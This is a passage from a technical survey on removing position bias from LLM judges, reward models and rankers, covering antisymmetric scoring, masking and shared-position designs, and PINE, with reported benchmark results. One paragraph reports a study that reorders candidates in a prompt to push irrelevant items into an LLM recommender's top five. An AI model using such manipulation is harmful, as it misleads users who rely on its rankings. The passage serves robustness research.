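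Köppel and colleagues also require τ to preserve the sign of its input. This makes the ranking transitive, meaning that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. The sine function is antisymmetric but does not always preserve sign. If the weighted features of x, y and z are 4, 2 and 0, then x beats y and y beats z, each with a score of sin(2) = 0.91. But x's score against z is sin(4) = −0.76, so z beats x.

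If τ preserves sign, DirectRanker ranks documents by the score w · f(x), so it can only produce rankings that scoring each document separately could also produce. Its predecessor, RankNet, is the special case τ(z) = tanh(z/2), which is the Bradley–Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

### What subtraction leaves out

A judge that scores answers separately cannot compare their texts directly, as a judge that reads them together can. If two long proofs differ in one line, that line can affect the judgment only through the difference between two independently computed scores.

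Subtraction also can't express a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, since that would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Cycles can arise when different criteria decide different pairs. For example, a might be more accurate than b, b clearer than c, and c much shorter than a.

When preferences come from a single quality scale, a difference of scores can represent them fully. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every item has a numerical label and the model predicts the difference between two items' labels. Under squared error, the best possible predictor is the difference between two scores, one for each item.

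### Subtracting two joint readings

To allow direct comparison and cycles, Zhou and colleagues use a network g that reads both items together, and they run it in both orders:

s(a,b) = g(a,b) − g(b,a).

A judge can score answer a against answer b as g(a, b) − g(b, a), where g can be any function. Swapping a and b then reverses the sign of the score. Any antisymmetric score, including a cyclic one, can be written this way by setting g to half of that score. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best predictor is antisymmetric whenever the loss treats the two orders alike, so in that case requiring antisymmetry doesn't rule out the best predictor.

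If g gives a judge's log-odds for the first candidate, half of g(a,b) − g(b,a) is the result of swap-and-average. Here, training uses the combined score too. Any position effect in g cancels before the loss is computed, so training doesn't penalize it. A developer who later runs only g(a,b) to save money may therefore find a strong position bias. The method needs two passes per pair in both training and use.

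### Combining separate encodings with a matrix

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues reads each answer separately but can still express cycles. It encodes each answer as a vector v instead of a single number, then combines two vectors using a skew-symmetric matrix M, which means that transposing M reverses its sign:

s(a,b) = v_aᵀ M v_b.

The score s(a,b) is a single number, so it equals its transpose, v_bᵀ Mᵀ v_a. Since Mᵀ = −M, this is −v_bᵀ M v_a, or −s(b,a).

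With two-dimensional vectors a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), the score can be a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the second coordinate is always 1, this reduces to a₁ − b₁, the Bradley–Terry difference. If both coordinates can vary, three answers can form a cycle. Take a = (1, 0), b = (−0.50, 0.87) and c = (−0.50, −0.87):

| Comparison | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.50) | 0.87 |
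| b against c | (−0.50) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.50) | 0.87 |
| c against a | (−0.50) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 | 0.87 |
| b against a | (−0.50) × 0 − 0.87 × 1 | −0.87 |

The three vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. The score is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from the first vector to the second, so it violates DirectRanker's sign condition and permits cycles. Each answer beats the next with a probability of 70%, and swapping two answers reverses the score's sign, as the last row shows. The full model uses vectors with more dimensions, made up of several two-dimensional blocks, and adds up the blocks' scores. It weights each block by a learned factor that depends only on the question, so the total score is still antisymmetric.

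Two dimensions are too few to represent a fourth answer, d, that beats all three answers in the cycle. An answer beats only those whose vectors lie less than 180° counterclockwise from its own, and three vectors spaced 120° apart cannot all lie within that range. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that representing a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it takes at least four dimensions, and that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle to which no such answer can be added.

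They solve this by adding a Bradley–Terry difference to the matrix term:

s(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + v_aᵀ M v_b.

If r is 2 for d and 0 for the others, and the matrix term stays between −1 and 1, then d beats every other answer by at least 1 while a, b and c still form their cycle.

The next table compares the three basic forms, assuming that a developer wants scores for all 28 pairs of eight answers.

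| Score | Passes through the model | Reads both answers together | Can express cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(a) − r(b) | 8 | No | No |
| g(a,b) − g(b,a) | 56 | Yes | Yes |
| v_aᵀ M v_b | 8 | No | Yes |

### Tests on cyclic preferences

Zhou and colleagues generated artificial preferences from a score difference and a cyclic term, and varied the strength of each. They trained RankNet and their joint network on 80,000 pairs. When the preferences were purely cyclic, RankNet's accuracy stayed close to 50%, while the joint network fit the data well. Without the cyclic term, the two models were about equally accurate.

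The UltraFeedback dataset rates answers on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. Zhang and colleagues built preference cycles from it by using a different criterion for each comparison in a cycle. On four such datasets, a Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, and the General Preference Model scored 100% on all four. The Bradley–Terry model could not have exceeded 67%, because it ranks the answers, and any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right.

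This confirms that the matrix form can learn cycles, but it was an easy test. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 examples, training lasted 50 epochs, and the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The cycles were also constructed, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are in real judgments.

Huang and colleagues added an answer that beats all three members of a cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognize this dominant answer, which appears in half of the six pairs, and then approached 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

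### Tests on ordinary preferences

On standard benchmarks the advantage is much smaller, except in one case. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the best vector size tried for each model. On RewardBench 2, the model picks the best of four answers instead of the better of two.

| Base model | Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | RewardBench | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
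| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| Gemma-2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

Cycles can't explain Gemma-2B's 7.4-point gain on RewardBench, because each item there is a separate pair, and a difference of scores can fit any collection of unrelated pairs. The extra dimensions may have made the small model easier to train. Gaps of less than a point probably mean little, because the accuracy of one version of Huang and colleagues' Llama hybrid rose from 70.67% to 71.25% when they removed the constraint on vector length.

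Results are also mixed when the score serves as a reward. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a General Preference Model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward. However, they also changed the training algorithm to normalize the reward separately for each block of the vector and adjust the blocks' weights when one begins to dominate.

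Zhang and colleagues changed only the reward and used an earlier algorithm called SPPO. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, replacing Bradley–Terry with the General Preference Model lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 42.55% to 39.45%. The unadjusted rate rose slightly, from 40.92% to 41.64%, as the answers became longer.

### The case for relaxing the constraint

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether training needs the antisymmetric formula. A reward model used to pick the best answer only has to rank answers correctly, not estimate the exact probability that one beats another. They therefore split each comparison into two training examples, labeling one answer a winner and the other a loser. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins and use its log-odds as the score.

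The Bradley–Terry model forces the two win probabilities for a pair to sum to 1. The classifier has to learn this from data, and can wrongly give both answers an 80% chance of winning. But it still reads each answer alone, so the input order can't affect which one scores higher. The argument therefore doesn't support trusting a judge that reads both answers together to learn order invariance from data.

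Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using small models that took a language model's representation of each answer as input. An existing reward model labeled the data in place of human annotators, which let the researchers control the share of wrong labels. They then had each model pick the best of 500 answers and measured the quality of its choice.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and this held for training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They also lost less accuracy as the share of wrong labels rose toward 38%, but they did worse than the Bradley–Terry models when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

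The hard constraint thus seems most useful for separate scoring when labels are clean. It is less clear whether this pattern holds when a developer trains a whole language model as the judge, because Sun and colleagues trained only small models on fixed representations.

### Judges that write their reasoning

All these formulas suit judges that compute a score directly from the network's internal representation of the text. A program can subtract two such scores or multiply two vectors, and training can backpropagate through the result to update the network.

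Antisymmetric scoring functions don't directly fit a judge that discusses both answers before naming a winner. The order of the answers can change what the judge writes about them, and the verdict depends on that text. Running the judge in both orders and subtracting the numerical verdicts is a form of swap-and-average, and the result may change if the reasoning is sampled again. If the judge writes about each answer separately and then scores it, order can't affect the scores, but the judge can no longer point out where one answer is right and the other wrong.

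## Hiding candidates from each other and giving them the same positions

Scoring each answer in its own prompt guarantees order invariance, but the judge then never processes the two answers together. Changing the attention mask and the position encoding can give the same guarantee for a single prompt that contains both answers, so the judge runs once per pair. Tokens in one answer can't attend to the other answer, both answers' position numbers start from the same value, and the tokens after the answers can attend to both.

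### The mask and the position numbers

Suppose the question has four tokens (q1 to q4), each answer has three, and the judge gives its verdict at token v. Each row of the table represents one token. Dots mark the tokens it can attend to, and crosses mark those that an ordinary causal mask would allow but this design blocks.

| Token | Usual position | New position | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 | v |
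|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 1 | 1 | ● | | | | | | | | | | |
| q2 | 2 | 2 | ● | ● | | | | | | | | | |
| q3 | 3 | 3 | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | | |
| q4 | 4 | 4 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | |
| a1 | 5 | 5 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| a2 | 6 | 6 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | |
| a3 | 7 | 7 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| b1 | 8 | 5 | ● | ● | ● | ● | × | × | × | ● | | | |
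| b2 | 9 | 6 | ● | ● | ● | ● | × | × | × | ● | ● | | |
| b3 | 10 | 7 | ● | ● | ● | ● | × | × | × | ● | ● | ● | |
| v | 11 | 8 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The verdict token's position can follow any rule that ignores the order of the candidates. Set-Based Prompting, from *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), continues the numbering from the end of the longest candidate, which gives position 8. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) skips one number for every candidate token, which gives position 11.

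When the answers differ in length, they start at the same position but end at different ones. If answer a has 3 tokens and answer b has 10, b ends right before the verdict under the first rule, while a ends eight positions before it. This gap is the same in both orders, so it can't cause position bias, but it could make the judge's attention depend on an answer's length.

### Why swapping the candidates changes nothing

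Suppose the developer now puts b before a.

1. Every token starts with the same vector and position number as before. Token a2 is now ninth in the prompt instead of sixth, but its position number is still 6.
2. In the first layer, a2 reads the question, a1 and itself, at the same distances as before, so its updated vector is the same. This is true of every candidate token, and the question's tokens can't read the candidates at all. The swap changes only where the program stores the vectors.
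3. Token v reads the question and both candidates. Their vectors and distances are the same as before, so each gets the same weight, and a weighted sum doesn't depend on which terms come first.
4. The next layer starts from the same vectors, so the argument repeats through the whole network and for every token that the judge then writes.

Apart from rounding errors, the output is therefore identical in both orders, whatever weights the network has learned.

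Egressy and Stühmer prove this in matrix form. Let each row of X hold one token's vector, and let P be the matrix that swaps the candidates' rows. An attention layer computes AXW, where A holds the attention weights and W produces the values. After the swap, the input is PX and the attention weights are PAPᵀ, so the output is

PAPᵀ · PXW = PAXW,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The new output is the old one with its rows swapped. The proof requires the mask to move with the tokens, so that a2 can read the same tokens after the swap as before. An ordinary causal mask fails this condition, because it lets b read a in one order and a read b in the other.

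### Why the design needs both changes

Order can enter through either the mask or the positions, so both have to change. If only the mask changes, token v in the example still attends to a3 from a distance of 4 and b3 from a distance of 1, and swapping the candidates exchanges these distances.

Giving candidates the same positions without hiding them from each other also creates a new problem. While processing the later candidate, the model can attend to words from the earlier one that have the same positions as the later one's own words, which never happens in ordinary text.

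Letting both candidates attend to each other would restore the symmetry but cause a different error, which Egressy and Stühmer point out. Suppose the answers are "Lyon is larger" and "Nice is smaller". Swapping the adjectives gives "Lyon is smaller" and "Nice is larger". With shared positions and unrestricted attention, both prompts contain the same six words at the same positions, so the model must give the same output for both. The model is order-invariant, but it can't distinguish which adjective belongs to which city. The mask fixes this by letting "larger" attend only to the words of its own answer.

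Two studies trained models with each change separately. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) used Google's Gemma 3 1B to choose among listed options, such as a robot's next move. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) used Llama 3.2 3B to rank 25 films for a user, and its method, InvariRank, combines both changes. For Amit's models, the table gives the flip rate, which is how often the choice changed when the options were reordered. For Bito and colleagues' models, it gives the agreement between rankings across orders, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

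| Change to the model | Flip rate, Amit | Rank agreement, Bito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.30% | 0.886 |
| Shared positions only | 12.16% | 0.539 |
| Mask only | 3.82% | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.11% | 0.988 |

The mask alone removed much of the order dependence. Shared positions without the mask made it worse than in the unmodified model and badly damaged the film rankings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues likewise found, in models without extra training, that the mask reduced variation across orders much more than the positions did.

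With both changes, Amit's other two models, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, still flipped on 1.2% and 0.7% of tests, down from 18.2% and 7.2%. These flips may come from rounding or from the numbers that Amit's prompt template puts in each option's tag. Gemma's flip rate was only 0.04% without training on shuffled options, so that training was not the main reason for the improvement.

### From longer prompts to order-free prompts

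The design began as a way to fit more text into early language models, which could process only a few thousand tokens at once. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) divides a long input into windows, blocks attention between them, reuses the same positions in each, and lets the final tokens attend to all of them. This let an existing model learn from several times as many worked examples in its prompt and classify text more accurately, without further training. As a side effect, the order of the windows can't affect the result.

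Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, identified two weaknesses in the evidence. The original comparison left out a strong and simple alternative, a weighted sum of the model's predictions from the separate windows. The method also caused the model to misinterpret questions and draw false inferences when answering required several reasoning steps, which matters for judges that reason before their verdict.

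Set-Based Prompting was designed to achieve order invariance, which had previously been a side effect. McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied it to eight existing models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families without training them, but they had to write separate code for each family. Developers who can reach a judge only through a company's interface usually can't change its attention mask. *Positional Overload* (2025) describes a related method, set encoding, which also places several texts at the same position, both to remove position bias and to process longer inputs.

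They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, with each option in quotation marks rather than labeled with a letter. For comparison, they ran the unmodified models with the options in normal and reversed order. This gives a range for each model, from the share of questions it got right in both orders to the share it got right in at least one. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell within this range for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct.

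That is a lenient test, because the unmodified model's average accuracy is the midpoint of the range. If a model is right in both orders on 40% of questions and in only one order on another 20%, the range is 40–60% and the average is 50%. An order-invariant version that scored 41% would pass, despite being nine points less accurate than the unmodified model's average.

A stricter test on MMLU used all 24 orders of the four options. With the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting scored within or above the middle half of the 24 results, but with Llama 3 it scored about as low as the worst order.

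McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lost accuracy: the model does less computation, the second option's tokens lose access to the first option, and the input looks unlike anything in training. An experiment in which one of ten documents contained the answer to a question supports the third reason. The model did best when the researchers split the documents into a few parallel groups, rather than making all ten parallel or none. Adding parallel groups reduces order dependence but makes the input less like the training data.

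If unfamiliar input is the problem, training should help. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the order-free format. On CommonsenseQA, which was not part of the training, the trained model answered more questions correctly in one run than the original model got right in at least one of two orders.

Some of this gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions rather than from the format. Brown and McIlroy also trained control models on ordinary prompts, and these did worse. But the main comparison tested the control models in the order-free format, which was new to them, so it doesn't show whether an order-invariant model beats an ordinary one when each uses the format it was trained on.

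The result also depended on the loss. Brown and McIlroy's successful version used

L = max(0, m − (p − n)),

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, n is that of the most likely wrong option, and m is the required margin between them. Ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answer lowered accuracy on all three test sets. They attribute this to the lack of any explicit penalty when a wrong option scores almost as high as the right one.

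### Set-LLM's design and its four steps

Set-LLM changes more of the model and always includes training. Within a candidate, each token can read the tokens after it as well as those before it. Egressy and Stühmer build the design in four steps:

1. Remove the position numbers.
2. Replace the causal mask with one that lets every prompt token read every other. The model's own output still follows left to right.
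3. Add position numbers that restart for each candidate.
4. Stop candidates from reading each other.

After the first two steps, the model is order-invariant, but its input is only a bag of words. The last two steps restore the word order within each candidate and keep the candidates separate.

The experiments used five base models: Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The four multiple-choice datasets were PIQA (two options per question), SIQA (three), ARC-Challenge (four) and CommonsenseQA (five). Each model was trained first on about 10,000 general instructions and answers, then on the dataset it would be tested on.

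Random-order accuracy is the average over all orders of the options. Adversarial accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order, and for two options it equals consistent accuracy. (For CommonsenseQA, both measures use 24 of the 120 possible orders.)

The next table shows Gemma 2B's accuracy at each step. It lists random-order and then adversarial accuracy in percent, with a single number where the two are equal. Only the last row includes the general instruction training.

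| Mask and positions | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, usual positions | 84.1, 76.8 | 55.2, 23.7 | 78.3, 69.6 | 74.8, 63.0 |
| Causal mask, no positions | 74.4, 63.6 | 35.7, 14.8 | 68.5, 57.3 | 63.2, 48.6 |
| Open mask, usual positions | 82.8, 76.5 | 57.6, 27.5 | 79.0, 71.0 | 74.4, 65.7 |
| Open mask, no positions | 74.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Open mask, shared positions | 81.2 | 51.3 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
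| Candidates hidden, shared positions | 84.3 | 57.8 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| Same, with instruction training | 85.8 | 65.0 | 80.2 | 76.2 |

Without position numbers, the model still loses 11 to 21 points in the adversarial test (second row), which confirms that a causal mask also reveals the order. Opening the mask doesn't help much if the usual positions remain (third row).

Hiding the candidates from each other raises accuracy by 2.6 to 6.5 points over the open mask with shared positions, even though both versions are order-invariant. Accuracy probably improves because the model can tell which words belong to which option, as in the example of the two cities.

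With the answers in random order, the full design is also 0.2 to 2.6 points more accurate than the ordinary model. The instruction training then adds 7.3 points on ARC-Challenge, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary model, so the new design seems to need more training. On the other three datasets, the instruction training adds at most 1.5 points.

Results for the other base models are similar. Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset when the answers were in random order, and in all 20 when the order was adversarial. It also usually beat a majority vote over every order. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other three, Set-LLM was more accurate than both the ordinary trained model and the untrained one in 10 of 12 cases.

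PIQA is the closest benchmark to pairwise judging because its questions have two options. Egressy and Stühmer don't report flip rates for the ordinary models, but the identity from the first section gives them. After the same instruction training, Gemma 2B flipped on 13.3% of pairs, and the three Llama models, from smallest to largest, flipped on 16.5%, 10.4% and 9.0%. Set-LLM reduced all four rates to zero and raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

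These models trained successfully with cross-entropy on the correct answer, the kind of loss that failed for Brown and McIlroy. Cross-entropy can therefore work with order-free prompts, and something else in Brown and McIlroy's setup, such as the choice of model or the amount of training, may have caused the drop.

Egressy and Stühmer present AI judges as a main use of their design, but the May 2025 version of their paper has no judge experiment. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version adds tasks with several documents to the possible uses and also mentions no judge results. Judging two answers of several hundred words may require a much more detailed comparison than answering a multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice options are usually a few words long, and a model can often recognize the right one without comparing it closely with the others.

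### Ranking recommendations with InvariRank

InvariRank (Bito and colleagues, April 2026) ranks products for a user from a prompt that contains the user's 20 most recent choices and 25 candidate items. Each item's tokens can attend to this history but not to the other items. An item's score is the average log-probability of the tokens in its description.

The ordinary model in this comparison had the same training and scoring as InvariRank but used the usual mask and positions. The measure of ranking quality is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model puts relevant items near the top of its first ten. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and InvariRank's second.

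| Model and dataset | Ranking quality | Rank agreement across orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.849 → 0.817 | 0.886 → 0.988 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.411 → 0.387 | 0.776 → 0.983 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.870 → 0.852 | 0.877 → 0.994 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.462 → 0.417 | 0.741 → 0.985 |

Unlike Set-LLM, InvariRank lost quality in every case. The relative loss ranged from 2% for Mistral on films to 10% for Mistral on books. Bito and colleagues cite the lack of interaction between candidates as a key limitation.

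In *Ranked by Position* (July 2026), Zhang, Cheng and Chen tested whether someone could exploit order dependence in such a system. They first moved one irrelevant film through all 25 places in the prompt, leaving the rest of the set unchanged. The film's mean rank differed by 3.09 places between its best and worst positions in the ordinary model, and by 0.06 in a version based on InvariRank.

They then tried 50 random orders for each of 300 irrelevant films and kept the order that ranked the film highest. The last column of the table gives the share of films that ranked outside the top five on average but entered it in at least one order.

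| Model | Ranking quality | Range of mean rank | Films promoted into the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | 0.829 | 3.09 | 12.0% |
| T5, which reads the list in both directions | 0.876 | 0.71 | 5.7% |
| Hidden candidates, shared positions | 0.784 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Each film scored in its own prompt | 0.763 | 0 | 0% |

The attack worked better where the model had less information about the items. On Amazon's books, it promoted 48.0% of irrelevant items under the same ordinary model and up to 57% under others.

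The study also tested the training methods from earlier sections. Training on shuffled lists barely helped, leaving the share of promoted films at 11.7%. A consistency penalty that compared the scores of the same items in two orders lowered the share to 0.7% for films and from 48.0% to 6.7% for books. Kumar and Joshi proposed this kind of content-matched penalty for pairs but did not test it. On books, the penalty preserved more ranking quality than the invariant design, though the invariant design removed the remaining exposure.

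The difference in quality between the last two rows of the table (0.784 and 0.763) must come from training or other details of the setup, not from comparing films when the model ranks them. Although InvariRank puts all the films in one prompt, it computes each score from only the user's history and that film's own description. A model that scores films in separate prompts has the same information.

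### How much comparison the mask leaves

The methods in this section differ in where information from two candidates can meet.

| Method | Where the candidates can meet |
|---|---|
| InvariRank and Amit's model | Only when a program compares their final scores |
| Set-Based Prompting | In the tokens after the candidates |
| Set-LLM | In the tokens after the candidates and in the question's tokens |

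For a pair of answers, the first type computes, in a single pass, the difference of separate scores described in the previous section. It has the same limits and can't express a cycle of preferences.

In Set-Based Prompting, the verdict token's vector contains information from both answers after the first layer, so what it attends to in the next layer can depend on both. But only tokens that come after both answers can compare them. Suppose two 200-token proofs differ in one line. In an ordinary judge, the tokens of the second proof can attend to the first, so the model can register the difference while it processes that line. With the mask, the model can detect the difference only at the tokens after both proofs.

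A judge that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to compare the answers, because every token it writes can attend to both. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that asking the model to think step by step moderately improved accuracy with Set-Based Prompting, as it did with ordinary prompts. This is more encouraging than Yang and colleagues' results for parallel windows, though the two studies used different tasks and neither tested judges.

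Set-LLM's mask stops the candidate answers from attending to each other directly, but information can still pass between them through the question. The question's tokens can attend to both answers, and each answer can attend to the question, so from the second layer on, an answer's tokens can pick up information about the other answer. The result is still order-invariant, because the question's tokens take the same kind of sum as the verdict token. This indirect route may be one reason why Set-LLM lost no accuracy, but Egressy and Stühmer did not test a version without it.

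Amit's results suggest that some tasks need little comparison between options. Hiding the options from each other raised accuracy on the main test for all three models (84.4% to 84.7%, 81.8% to 85.0% and 91.1% to 92.2%). On unfamiliar data, accuracy rose or fell by less than a point, but the models' probabilities became less accurate for all three, which would matter to a developer who uses a judge's probabilities as rewards. The ordinary model was still better on some questions with two options and some with many. Amit trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

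The most direct evidence on judges comes from research on making them faster. When a model processes text, it stores the keys and values of every token, and a judge can save time by reusing the ones computed when an answer was written. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this reuse with Llama-3.2-3B, which had to choose the best of four answers and give a final answer of its own. In one setting, four agents wrote their answers independently, so the stored keys and values of each answer contained no information about the others, but the judge still used the usual consecutive positions.

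| Benchmark | Same choice as the ordinary judge | Accuracy of the final answer, ordinary judge → reuse |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.1% | 49.0% → 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 23.9% | 67.3% → 20.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 39.8% | 28.6% → 41.0% |

On the first two benchmarks, the two judges agreed about as often as they would have if one had picked among the four answers at random. The lack of comparison between candidates may not be the only cause, because the stored values also came from the agents' prompts rather than the judge's. Liang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that blocked reading between candidates in an otherwise ordinary judge. They concluded that this reading is crucial for reproducing the ordinary judge's choices.

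The masked judge can differ from the ordinary judge and still judge well, because the ordinary judge's choice may itself depend on the order, and switching between answers does no harm when both are correct. The masked judge also had no training with the mask. Set-Based Prompting lowered the accuracy of some models that had not been trained with it, whereas Set-LLM kept its accuracy after training with its new mask and positions. The collapse on GSM8K is still a strong reason not to hide candidates from each other in an existing judge without retraining it.

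## Letting candidates read each other without using their input order

Hiding the candidates from each other makes the judge order-invariant but prevents it from comparing them directly. PINE (position-invariant inference) allows that comparison. Wang and colleagues traced position bias to the causal mask and the position encoding, and designed PINE to work on existing models without training. Each answer can attend to all of the other, and the model assigns the answers' positions based on their content instead of their order in the prompt.

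### Where each token sees the two answers

PINE first changes the attention mask so that every token in each answer can attend to every token in the other. It keeps the causal mask within each answer, which preserves word order.

The new mask would make some tokens attend to text with higher position numbers than their own, which never happened in training. For example, if answer a has positions 5 to 7 and answer b has 8 to 10, a's tokens would attend to b's higher-numbered tokens. PINE avoids this by making the position numbers depend on which token is attending, so that a token's own answer always comes after the other answers.

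The table uses the prompt from the previous section, with four question tokens, three tokens in each answer and a verdict token v. Each row gives the position numbers used for one token's attention, and blank cells mark the tokens it can't attend to.

| Token that reads | q1–q4 | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1–4 | 8 | | | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| a3 | 1–4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
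| b1 | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| b3 | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | |
| v, if a is more important | 1–4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| v, if b is more important | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The row for b3 is the one an ordinary judge would use if a came first, and the row for a3 is the one it would use if b came first. In the first layer, each answer therefore gets the same vectors it would have if it came second. The designs differ from the second layer on, because under PINE the vectors of the answer being read already contain information from the other answer.

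### Importance scores

The tokens after the answers, including everything the judge writes, also need an order for the two answers. PINE puts the more important answer nearer. To measure importance, it computes attention weights without any position encoding:

importance(i, j) = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d),

where q_i is the query of the reading token, k_j is the key of the token it reads, and d is the length of these vectors. The importance of answer a to the verdict token v is the average over a's tokens:

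importance(v, a) = Σ importance(v, j) / |a|, summed over the tokens j in a,

where |a| is the number of tokens in a. When the reader is itself a candidate, PINE also sums over the reader's tokens. With only two answers this step has no effect, because each answer has just one other to place.

Suppose a has 100 tokens that receive a total weight of 0.30, and b has 300 tokens that receive 0.45. The averages per token are 0.0030 and 0.0015, so a goes nearer to the verdict even though b received more total weight. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the division by token count replaced the position bias with a length bias. Using the highest-scoring token instead of the average gave noticeably worse results.

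The model repeats this calculation for every later token, in every layer and in every attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). As a result, a may be nearest in one head and b in another.

Rotary encoding tends to favor nearby text, so this rule gives extra weight to the answer that a head already weights more. Wang and colleagues tried the reverse rule on questions about retrieved documents, and it did worse. The extra weight depends on the answers' content, so it can't cause flips, but it may be undeserved. For example, an answer that repeats the question's wording might draw more attention without being better.

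### The proof by induction

The proof uses the same layer-by-layer argument as for hidden candidates, with an added step for the positions. Suppose the vectors entering some layer are the same in both orders, as they are before the first layer. Then the queries and keys are the same, and so are the importance scores, which use no positions. The new positions are also the same, because the scores determine them. The layer's output is therefore the same, and by induction so is the output of every later layer.

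The proof holds only if both changes apply to every layer, head and token. If a single head kept the usual positions, its output would depend on answer order and would pass that dependence to all later layers. The proof also assumes that each answer keeps its name when it moves, an assumption discussed in the next section.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat compared two answers to the question of who created Superman. Without PINE, it picked the one-sentence answer for being direct when that answer came first, and the longer answer for being detailed when the order was swapped. With PINE, it chose the longer answer in both orders.

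### When two answers tie

The proof doesn't cover ties. If both answers have the same importance for some token, the scores can't determine which one goes nearer. A sorting routine may then leave them in their input order, so that order affects the result again.

In exact arithmetic, ties would be rare except between identical answers, where they are harmless. But models usually compute with rounded numbers. A common format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so scores of 0.003000 and 0.003005 both round to 0.003006.

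Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, measured how often such ties occur when PINE sorts 30 documents. On average, only 17.3 of the 30 scores were distinct. If the scores were spread evenly over a fixed set of values, that set would contain about 24 values, and two answers would tie about 4% of the time. At that rate, Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), would have about 40 ties for every token after the answers.

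This is a rough estimate from a different task, and a tie in one head may barely change the verdict. Still, ties mean that PINE's guarantee isn't exact in bfloat16, and the verdict on a very close pair could flip. The example in Wang and colleagues' published code uses float16, which keeps three more binary digits and should make ties about eight times rarer. A developer could make the guarantee exact by breaking ties according to the answers' text, for instance alphabetically.

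### PINE on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on the 23 datasets of RewardBench. The judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, with random sampling switched off. Each table cell gives the ordinary judge's accuracy with the answers in random order, then its accuracy with PINE.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.3 → 85.6 | 41.6 → 41.5 | 67.0 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 73.4 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
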